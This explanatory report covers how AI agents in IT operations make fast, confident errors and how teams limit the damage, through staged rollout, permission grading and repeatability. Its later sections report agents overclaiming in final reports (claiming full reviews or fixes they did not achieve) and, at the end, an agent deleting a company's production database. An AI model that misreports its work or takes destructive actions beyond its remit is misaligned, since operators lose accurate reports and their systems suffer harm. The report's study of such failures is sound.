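# Containing fast, confident errors by AI agents in IT operations

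## What an operations agent does and where its errors enter

An operations agent is a language model connected to tools that let it inspect or change live IT systems. The model only produces text, and software around it reads some of that text as commands (fetch this log, restart that server, change this setting) and carries them out. Early systems mostly summarised alerts and incident reports; newer ones plan several steps and edit settings directly. An agent can be wrong without showing any doubt, and a wrong command runs as smoothly as a right one. Containment means limiting the harm a wrong action does, whether or not anyone prevents the error itself. The discussion here covers errors made during legitimate work, not attacks on agents or agents that deliberately evade oversight.

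### Production, configuration and change

In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google brings AI into site reliability engineering, its discipline for keeping large services running. They point out that a test environment contains a failure, while a faulty action in production, the live systems users depend on, can disrupt a service widely and at once. They expect agents' speed and scale to enlarge the blast radius, the set of systems, data and users that one wrong action can affect.

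Much of what operators change is configuration rather than program code: the settings that determine where a router forwards traffic, how much memory a database may take or which servers share the load of a website. A one-line edit can look well formed and still cut off a whole site. Organisations therefore use change management, a procedure in which someone proposes a change, someone else reviews it, and the team applies it at an agreed time and records what happened. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood describe the usual routine for ordinary software, in which engineers build a new version, run it through automated tests, roll it out across the machines and watch the graphs for sudden jumps.

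An operations agent's daily work is a cycle of monitoring, investigating, deciding, acting and checking. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, gives a typical case. A service becomes too slow shortly after a routine software release, and an alert goes off. The agent looks up what changed recently and who owns the service, then runs a few queries on logs and measurements to distinguish between possible causes. It then proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Any change to the system must still pass policy checks and a trial on a small part of production, with conditions that trigger a rollback.

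Google's AI Operator follows much the same cycle. It receives an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, and selects a remedy. A person must approve the remedy first for critical operations, but the system acts alone on minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the alert has not cleared. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the system has handled thousands of incidents this way, though the figure comes from Google itself. Across the wider literature, Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configuration, which is the riskier part of the cycle.

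### A script repeats its rule, an agent chooses its steps

Operators have automated their work for decades, mostly with scripts. A script is a fixed list of instructions, such as "if the disk is more than 90% full, delete the temporary files." Another person can read it before it runs, and it does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. If a rule is wrong, the script repeats the error everywhere it runs, but a reviewer can find the faulty line.

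An agent has no preset list of steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives its standing instructions and a task, then responds with a structured request to use a tool. The tool runs and returns its result to the model, which either requests another tool or gives a final answer. Each result is added to the text from which the model produces its next step, so the sequence of steps develops during the run. An agent that finds an odd log line in its second step may spend the next ten steps investigating it, while another run of the same task never opens that log.

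This flexibility is the reason for using agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that Google's systems have outgrown what deterministic automation (the kind that always does the same thing given the same input) can fully handle, and nobody can write a rule in advance for a fault nobody has seen. But the flexibility also means that a reviewer has no complete procedure to read beforehand. In practice, the two forms also mix. An agent can write a script and then run it on every machine in the fleet, in which case the model chose the rule and the script applies it mechanically.

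### Where errors enter the cycle

Errors enter most obviously during investigation, when an agent performs root cause analysis, which *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) defines as identifying the originating fault behind a system failure. This is hard because one failure can spread through many components, and the symptom often appears far from the source. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on reports of cloud incidents, found that models often omit critical technical details and invent plausible causes. In one incident, users could not upload files. The model correctly identified file upload as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. The wrong answer still earned high automatic scores because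 the scoring rewarded words shared with the correct report.

A wrong diagnosis usually begins with a problem earlier in the investigation. In the recorded investigations behind *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents sometimes retrieved the useful evidence but misread it or gave it too little weight. Others confirmed that the connections between services were normal but did not go on to check routing or configuration, the remaining possible causes. Evidence can also be out of date. An agent may reason correctly from router settings it read twenty minutes ago and still be wrong because a colleague has since changed them.

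An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still get one detail of the command wrong, such as the server name. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which agents tended to call tools in the same order from run to run but with different parameters. In operations, a parameter often specifies which machine to change. Errors can also enter when the agent checks its work. AI Operator stops when the alert clears, which is a sensible rule, but an alert can clear because traffic fell in the evening, even if the fault remains.

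Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. By the time a command reaches the router, the mistaken belief behind it may be several steps old, and the command may be valid. A safeguard that inspects only the final command can catch a forbidden action but is unlikely to catch a permitted one taken for a bad reason.

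### Why the same task can run differently

An agent is non-deterministic: it can give different outputs or take different actions when the same task runs again. Some of this variation is deliberate. At each point the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The temperature setting controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so one would expect identical output on every run.

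*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. The company's researchers sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

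The cause is the way computers add. They store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in one run and "know" came out ahead in another.

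Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes between runs. Yuan and colleagues point to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), whose scheduling can affect the order. Thinking Machines objects that a GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data, and says the main cause is batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, influences how the software splits up the arithmetic. An operator's agent can therefore take a different step because other people are using the same model at that moment. With routines that keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even after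 some tuning.

Hardware also affects a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four fairly small models on two types of GPU, varying the number of GPUs and the batch size and always choosing the most likely token. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% between set-ups. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes newer routines for most of a model's arithmetic that gave bit-identical results on three generations of GPU. Organisations that run their own models are therefore increasingly able to remove this source of variation. Most customers of a hosted model cannot, and some can no longer set the temperature either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists temperature in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that this Anthropic model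 no longer supports.

One different token can change the outcome of an agent's run because it feeds into everything the agent does afterward. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared two runs of a coding agent on the same task at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. An onlooker could not have told from the wording at that point which run would fail.

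The remaining variation comes from outside the arithmetic, through changes to the context (all the text in front of the model) or to the model itself. The context sometimes changes in ways nobody thinks to check. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserted the current date into its instructions. Experiments that ran past midnight therefore sent different text to seemingly identical set-ups, and the resulting differences could be mistaken for a hardware effect. An operations agent's context changes all the time because it reads live logs and device states. The model may also change, often without the customer being able to tell. Murphy and Underwood warn that a system sold under one name at 16:18 may not be the same system at 18:16, since the provider may have installed a newly trained version or rewritten its hidden instructions.

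### A repeatable answer can be wrong

Removing all this variation would not by itself make an agent correct, because a deterministic system can be wrong every time, as a script with a bad rule is. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) notes, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." If the model in the file-upload incident had blamed the database in all of a thousand runs, it would still have been wrong, because the load balancer was at fault.

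Lower temperature can make results worse. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while another showed no significant difference. Repeatability is instead useful for debugging and audits, where an engineer wants to see a past run again. Khatchadourian distinguishes rerunning the agent with live tools from replaying it against stored tool results. A live rerun mixes changes in the agent's behaviour with changes in the systems it reads, and a replay removes the second kind of change. After an incident the live systems have usually changed, so a team that kept no stored results can no longer repeat the original conditions.

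### Preventing, detecting, limiting and repairing

Safeguards can prevent an error, detect it, limit its spread or repair the damage, and a safeguard that does one of these jobs well may do nothing for the others. If an agent is about to install a faulty setting on a group of servers, prevention keeps the setting from reaching any of them, for example through a test that fails. Detection means that a person or a monitoring tool detects the fault after it has arrived. Limiting keeps the number of affected servers small. Repair restores service, which may take more than putting the old setting back if the fault has damaged data.

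Unlike prevention and detection, limiting does not depend on recognising the error. A rule that the agent must pause after changing five servers applies equally to good and bad changes. Prevention and detection need some sign that the change is wrong, and a confident, well-formed error gives few. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) sets out requirements for network operators that cover all four jobs. It requires that the power to propose a change stay separate from the power to commit it, and that the proposal take a form that software can check. It also requires controlled deployment, with monitoring and a route to recovery, and a record that links each request to its inputs, checks, actions and results.

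Existing safeguards were developed for human mistakes, so we first need to establish how an agent's errors differ. The work then follows a single change. The operator decides what the agent may see and alter, and sets its autonomy level, which specifies the steps that happen without a person. The change is tested outside production and then goes to a person for approval. It is released in stages, with monitoring and a way to stop. If the change proves faulty, the team undoes it and recovers. Before giving the agent more freedom, the team tests both the agent and the safeguards.

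In an invented example, a company needs to make the same configuration change to 400 routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. Working on one router at a time, an operations agent takes 10 seconds for each, and a person takes 10 minutes. The change contains a fault that becomes visible 5 minutes after the first router receives it.

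## How AI errors differ from human mistakes

Many safeguards work because people make mistakes in familiar ways. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments so that none is left inside the patient. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) starts from such examples and argues that AI systems need new kinds of safeguards.

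By their account, human mistakes cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and people out of their depth often admit it. A language model's mistakes seem to occur at random and are spread evenly across subjects, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its right ones. In their example, a model may correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a basic error about what money is.

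Operations teams rely on the pattern of human mistakes when they give a new engineer the routine changes, avoid risky work at the end of a long shift and look again when someone says "I'm not sure about this one." If Schneier and Sanders are right, none of these habits protects against an agent's errors. However, they support their argument with no measurements, and they acknowledge some similarities between models and people. For instance, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes how people respond to opinion polls. They also don't discuss speed, which matters a great deal once a model can change live systems.

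### Speed

How far an error spreads depends on how quickly the changes go out and how long it takes to stop them:

changes made before a stop = rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

In the router example, the agent changes six routers a minute and the fault takes five minutes to show, so 30 routers have the faulty setting by the first alarm. If a colleague then needs two minutes to read the alarm and halt the agent, the total rises to 42. A person who makes the same mistake but takes ten minutes per router is halfway through the second one when the same alarm goes off, so only one router has the fault.

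The formula holds only while there are routers left to change. The agent would finish all 400 in about 67 minutes, and an agent that changed them all in parallel could finish before the first symptom appeared. Working slowly doesn't help either if a fault stays hidden long enough. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), Microsoft traced an outage in November 2026 to a software defect that had entered its systems in July. A person needs about 67 working hours to change 400 routers, so a fault that takes four months to show would reach every router at either pace.

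Telling the agent to wait five minutes after each router may not work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a stated time, and all the agents could consult a clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. On each task's longest request, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about a third of the period. The study measured how long agents work, which is not quite the same as how long they pause between steps. Even so, it is safer to put the pause in the software that carries out the commands than in the agent's instructions.

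Scripts can spread an error just as fast, as an outage at Cloudflare showed in November 2025. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, one of its systems tells human visitors from bots using a file of "features", the traits of a web request that help identify a bot. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and each new version went to every machine in the network.

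At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query had always returned a single list of features because it had access to only one set of tables. The change gave it access to a second set, and the query didn't filter out duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features. The new version exceeded the limit of 200 for the software on Cloudflare's machines, and the software crashed. No agent was involved. The query ran exactly as written, but it depended on an assumption that was no longer true.

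The report's timeline puts the first errors in customers' traffic at 11:28 (its opening paragraph gives 11:20). An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, so faster detection could have saved at most three minutes. The team took another 173 minutes, until 14:24, to stop the creation and spread of new files. At one file every five minutes, that was enough time for about 35 files, each sent to the whole network.

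Stopping the failure took so long partly because the symptoms were misleading. Cloudflare was updating its database in stages, so at first the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file when it ran on an old one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the team initially suspected an attack. A fixed script can look erratic if the conditions around it change.

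The following month, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explained why the damage was so widespread. The company releases new software in steps, first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and can reverse a bad release automatically. Configuration changes skipped those steps and reached the whole network within seconds. Martin Greenfield, head of the monitoring company Quod Orbis, said in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that automated configuration which spreads instantly across a global network "also scales failure". A second outage, on December 5, also began with an instant configuration change and affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

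Machines could therefore apply changes quickly long before agents arrived. Agents also speed up the decision about what to change. With a script, someone had to diagnose the problem, choose a remedy and write the rule, which took minutes or days and gave colleagues a chance to object. An agent can do that work in seconds and then send the result through the same kind of distribution system that Cloudflare used.

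### Confidence

A script either runs or stops with an error, and gives no indication of confidence. When a person hesitates, colleagues take it as a sign of doubt and act on it. An agent will state its confidence as a percentage if asked, and there are two ways to judge whether that number is any good.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. If an agent states 80% confidence for each of 100 changes and 80 of them succeed, it is well calibrated. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. The usual measure pairs each success with each failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher score. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

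An agent can be well calibrated without stating higher confidence for its successes than for its failures, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its changes and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but that number doesn't help the operator decide which changes to check. Another agent might state 99% for every success and 98% for every failure. If it fails often, it is badly calibrated, but an operator who noticed the pattern could send every change below 99% to a person and catch all the errors.

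In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in many of the others. Each agent attempted each task five times and, when it finished, rated its confidence in its work.

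Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their true success rate on average. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Schneier and Sanders's claim that a model is equally confident whether right or wrong is therefore partly out of date. However, an operator deciding whether to let a particular change through still cannot rely on stated confidence to identify failures.

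The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Anthropic's Fable models. Neither benchmark involves running IT systems, and Rabanser and colleagues tested only one version of the software around the models for each benchmark.

Later results on newer models are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its ratings fell between 90% and 100%, which left little room to distinguish doubtful answers from the rest. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident in a harder version of the test with buried evidence.

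The same paper warns that the share of wrong answers given with high confidence depends heavily on the scoring. A provisional rescoring left fewer wrong answers, and about half of them had a stated confidence above 80%. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration scores rose when they dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

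Agents appear to be worse at judging long pieces of work than single answers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes across several files. A second copy of the same model then inspected each fix and estimated the chance that it was correct. The copies predicted a success rate of 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against an actual rate of 35%; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%. Their estimates were barely better than guessing at separating correct fixes from incorrect ones, with discrimination between 0.51 and 0.58.

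Estimates made before any work began were slightly better at distinguishing success from failure than those made after seeing the finished work, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of an internal setting. A copy of the model reviewing the tidy-looking fix estimated 82%, but the fix failed. An operator who asks an agent to check its own well-formed router command can expect the same kind of reassurance.

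Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copies to look for bugs instead of judging whether the fix was correct. The share of failed fixes that received a confident prediction of success fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad fixes by about the same amount, so it improved calibration but didn't make bad fixes easier to identify. For the other two models, scores fell more for bad fixes than for good ones, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

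*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that stated confidence consistently exceeded actual success, but it describes the scores as useful for ranking cases by how likely they are to succeed. Because how well the scores separate successes from failures varies so much between models and tasks, an organisation would need to test this on its own changes before using confidence scores to decide which changes a person should review.

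*Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer to operations because its models work in a terminal, the text window where engineers type commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and all were overconfident on both sets of tasks. On the harder set, the gap between predicted and actual success was 15 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, and 41 for a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B. Every model lowered its estimates on the harder tasks, as a person might, but by less than its success rate fell. Companies that choose a small model to run on their own machines may therefore get one that is especially poor at judging its chances.

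Agents also show misplaced confidence in the reports they write when they finish. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared what 12 models reported with the record of what they had done. When asked to review a set of files, the agents left some unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, so more than half of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. In the router example, an agent would make the same error if it checked 250 routers and reported that all 400 had passed.

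This habit differs between models and does not depend only on their skill. In one case from *sudo L7* (2026), a test of difficult engineering work, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but began its report by saying that it had fixed the fraud labelling, although known labelling problems remained. Opus failed the task. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, added checks to expose the other problems and stated what it could not repair without the real data.

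A confident tone matters because people act on it. *The real risk of AIOps*, an opinion column by the consultant Alan Nekhom in Fierce Network, describes a telecoms team handling a failure at two in the morning. Someone asks an AI assistant for the standard rollback procedure, and it immediately returns a clean list of numbered steps. The steps come from an earlier release, before a change to the network's layout, and following them makes the failure worse. The story is an illustration, not a documented incident, but the error is an ordinary one. A colleague who sounded hesitant might have prompted someone to check the document.

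### Repetition

A faulty script repeats its mistake on every machine, while a person who does the same job by hand is more likely to mistype one address and get the rest right. Agents can err in either way, so it helps to measure how steadily they succeed or fail at one task. Rabanser and colleagues use a score called outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

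Here p is the share of runs on a given task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time (p = 1) or fails every time (p = 0). At p = 0.9, it scores 0.8² = 0.64. At p = 0.5, when the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, it scores 0.

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability p = 0.9 on each run has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing five in a row. With p = 0.5, the chance is about 3%. An agent that looks dependable in a single demonstration can therefore easily fail during a week of daily use.

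Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different consistency scores. Suppose both succeed in 60% of all runs. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task and scores only 0.04. A team can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it may fail any task on any run.

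Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all 15 models. They set the temperature to zero wherever users could control it, so deliberate random sampling explains little of the variation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. These results fit Schneier and Sanders's description of errors that come at seemingly random times.

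When a job covers many machines, it also matters whether errors occur separately or together. In the earlier example, the agent changes 30 routers before the first alarm, and each change might have a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a mistake on one router does not affect the chance of a mistake on the next. With a common-cause error, one wrong belief or rule produces the same mistake in many places. There is then a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood the job and gets every router wrong, and a 98% chance that it gets them all right.

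| | Independent errors | Common-cause error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad changes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one bad change | about 45% | 2% |
| Chance that all 30 are bad | practically zero | 2% |

Both cases average 0.6 bad routers (30 × 2%). With independent errors, the chance that all 30 changes are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one bad router. These problems are frequent but usually small, with three or more bad routers only about 2% of the time. A common-cause error is rare but breaks all 30 routers.

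A trial on one router is very useful against a common-cause error. If the first router works properly for long enough that the fault would have appeared, the other 29 should work too. The same trial reveals almost nothing about independent errors, because the first router has a 98% chance of being fine regardless of the others. To catch those errors, the team needs to check every router, and it can usually repair the odd bad one without much disruption.

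Common-cause errors make backup equipment less useful. Suppose each site has two routers, so that one can take over if the other fails, and each router has a 2% chance of getting a bad change. If errors are independent, the chance that both routers get one is 2% of 2%, or 1 in 2,500. That chance rises to 2% if the errors have a common cause, because the same error breaks both routers.

Agents can make both independent and common-cause errors, depending on how they reach their decisions. An agent that works out the command separately for each router may occasionally enter a wrong address, and these slips are largely independent. If it decides once and writes a script for all the routers, any misunderstanding affects every one. The same happens if it works out each command separately but consults the same outdated document each time. People make common-cause errors too, for example when a whole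 team follows a faulty written procedure. But when people take ten minutes per router, someone has a reasonable chance of noticing the error before the thirtieth.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company might ask a second model to check the first, hoping the two will not make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' errors differ, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, which covered 71 models, each question had three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. In another, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random picks.

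When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the two strongest models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from two different brands. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

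These results are evidence against part of Schneier and Sanders's account. If errors were spread randomly across all areas of knowledge, different models would rarely give the same wrong answer. An error that looks random to someone watching one agent can be one that most other models would also make.

Shared errors also weaken any check that one model performs on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A model checking an operations agent may approve a wrong diagnosis for the same reason. A test connection through the changed router avoids this problem because its result does not depend on a language model's judgment.

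The 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing repeated runs of two models and dividing the cases in which both give the same wrong answer by all the cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose that in 100 comparisons both models are right 80 times, exactly one is wrong 12 times and both are wrong 8 times, with the same wrong answer in 6 of those 8. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 6 out of 8, or 75%. The newer measure gives 6 out of 20, or 30%, which better reflects how often a second model would fail to expose an error.

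AI models sometimes appear to share an error because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. Every model chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six more, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

Several models can also make the same wrong forecast about whether they will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began on programming tasks, whether each attempt would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the researchers instead had the models look for bugs in the finished fixes, all three agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of the shared forecasts were right. Unanimous approval from several models is weak evidence of success if they all tend to be optimistic.

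### Whether agents err more often than people

The measurements so far compare agents with answer keys and each other, so they don't show whether an agent makes more mistakes than an engineer would in the same job. News reports of outages may seem to answer that question, especially after a run of failures in November 2026 that many people blamed on AI.

Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 12 and took more than 24 hours to recover fully. On November 13, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide. On November 16, transactions at the bank JPMorganChase were delayed. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) quoted stranded travellers who wondered if there had been a cyberattack.

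Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. IBTimes UK reports that a routine shift of Teams traffic exposed a defect in Microsoft's gateway servers while about 14% of capacity was already out of service. As servers stopped responding, their traffic overloaded the remaining ones, until more than 80% were down. At the FAA, older communications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and investigators looked at a site where a contractor had been installing a new router. The head of the FAA said that investigators had found no evidence of an AI-related cause. Both sets of findings were preliminary.

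There may not have been an unusual wave of failures. Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose team compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks, said they were "up a little bit" but not significantly, and that outages across the internet were roughly the same as before (MeriTalk, 2026). CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) also doubted that everything was breaking at once. A few very visible failures within days of each other can look like a trend even when the total number has barely changed.

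Karas's count covers outages of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of them AI agents caused. Agents' errors could have risen while the total held steady if other causes became less common, and a higher total would not have proved that agents were to blame.

Outages are difficult to sort by cause. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* attributes the JPMorganChase delays to a software bug, while *The Outage Flu of 2026* attributes them to a hardware bug. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, says problems at banks followed a rapid series of security patches for flaws that AI had discovered. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, also cites experts who blame such hurried patching, as well as decades-old infrastructure. If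 a person rushes out a faulty patch because an AI tool found the flaw, one could count the outage as a human error or as an effect of AI. Companies have an interest in how these outages are classified, and Amazon has described outages involving its own AI tools as user error.

Even a perfect list of causes would not give an error rate, because calculating a rate also requires the number of changes made. Suppose a company traces ten outages in a year to people and five to agents. If people made 10,000 changes and agents made 1,000, the agents caused outages at five times the human rate (0.5% against 0.1%). With the same outage reports but 50,000 agent changes, the agents' rate would be 0.01%, a tenth of the human rate.

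User complaints have the same limitation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted reports of agent failures by type and found unwarranted certainty in 237 of them, or 3.6%. The rate across all tasks can't be calculated from these reports, because users seldom report tasks that went well and can't report errors that nobody has noticed.

Error rates also depend on the kind of work. If a company gives its agents only routine changes and keeps the hard ones for senior engineers, the agents may have a lower error rate even if they are worse at any given job. A fair comparison would need a log of every change by agents and people, sorted by difficulty, with the same definition of failure for both. Where failures are rare, it would also need a very large number of changes to detect a real difference.

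## Deciding what the agent may see and change

A company can decide what an agent may see and change without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes, because the decision depends on how much damage a wrong action could do, and the company can judge that from the action itself. For example, an agent with no way to delete backups won't delete one by mistake, however often it errs.

### Grading each action

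The first step is to list every action the agent's tools allow, including those nobody intends it to take. If a login for managing web addresses can also delete a database, both actions belong on the list. Some agents have a raw shell, which accepts any command an engineer could type. The team can't list all of those commands, so it has to grade the shell by the most harmful command it would accept.

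The team then grades each action by reversibility (whether people could undo it, and how quickly) and by blast radius (how much a mistake could affect). An action that changes nothing is read-only. The agent may act alone where a mistake would be small and easy to undo. It needs a person's approval where a mistake would be widespread or hard to undo, but not both. The agent may never take an action where a mistake would be both widespread and hard to undo. Its login lacks permission for those actions, so a person who needs one done must use their own login.

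For the network of 400 routers, the list might include these six actions:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | What a mistake could affect | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a router's log | Nothing to undo | Nothing, if the log contains no passwords | Read-only |
| Move one site's traffic to its spare link | Yes, in seconds | One site | Act alone |
| Restart one router | Service returns in minutes, but evidence in its memory does not | One site | After approval |
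| Change the routing on one router | Usually, unless the change cuts off access to the router | One site | After approval |
| Make the same change on all 400 routers | Yes, but it takes time | The whole network | After approval, in stages |
| Delete the backup of the routers' settings | No | Every router that later needs its old settings | Never |

A routing change can be hard to undo even when the old setting is on file. A wrong route can cut the connection engineers use to reach the router, and someone then has to travel to the site. The team needs to ask whether the undo command would still work after the mistake, not just whether one exists.

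Small actions can also do serious harm when an agent repeats them. Moving traffic to a spare link affects one site, but an agent that is wrong about the spare links could do it at every site within the hour. Similarly, a site with two routers stays online if the agent restarts one, but not if it restarts both. Permission to act alone should therefore have a numerical limit, such as one site until a person has checked the result, and the tool itself should enforce it.

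Some risk grades change with conditions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking a group of machines out of the system that distributes traffic. Draining a cell may carry little risk on a normal day but high risk when demand in the region peaks.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI coding tool. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to April 24. Nearly all the public details come from two interested parties, PocketOS's founder and Railway, the company that hosted the database.

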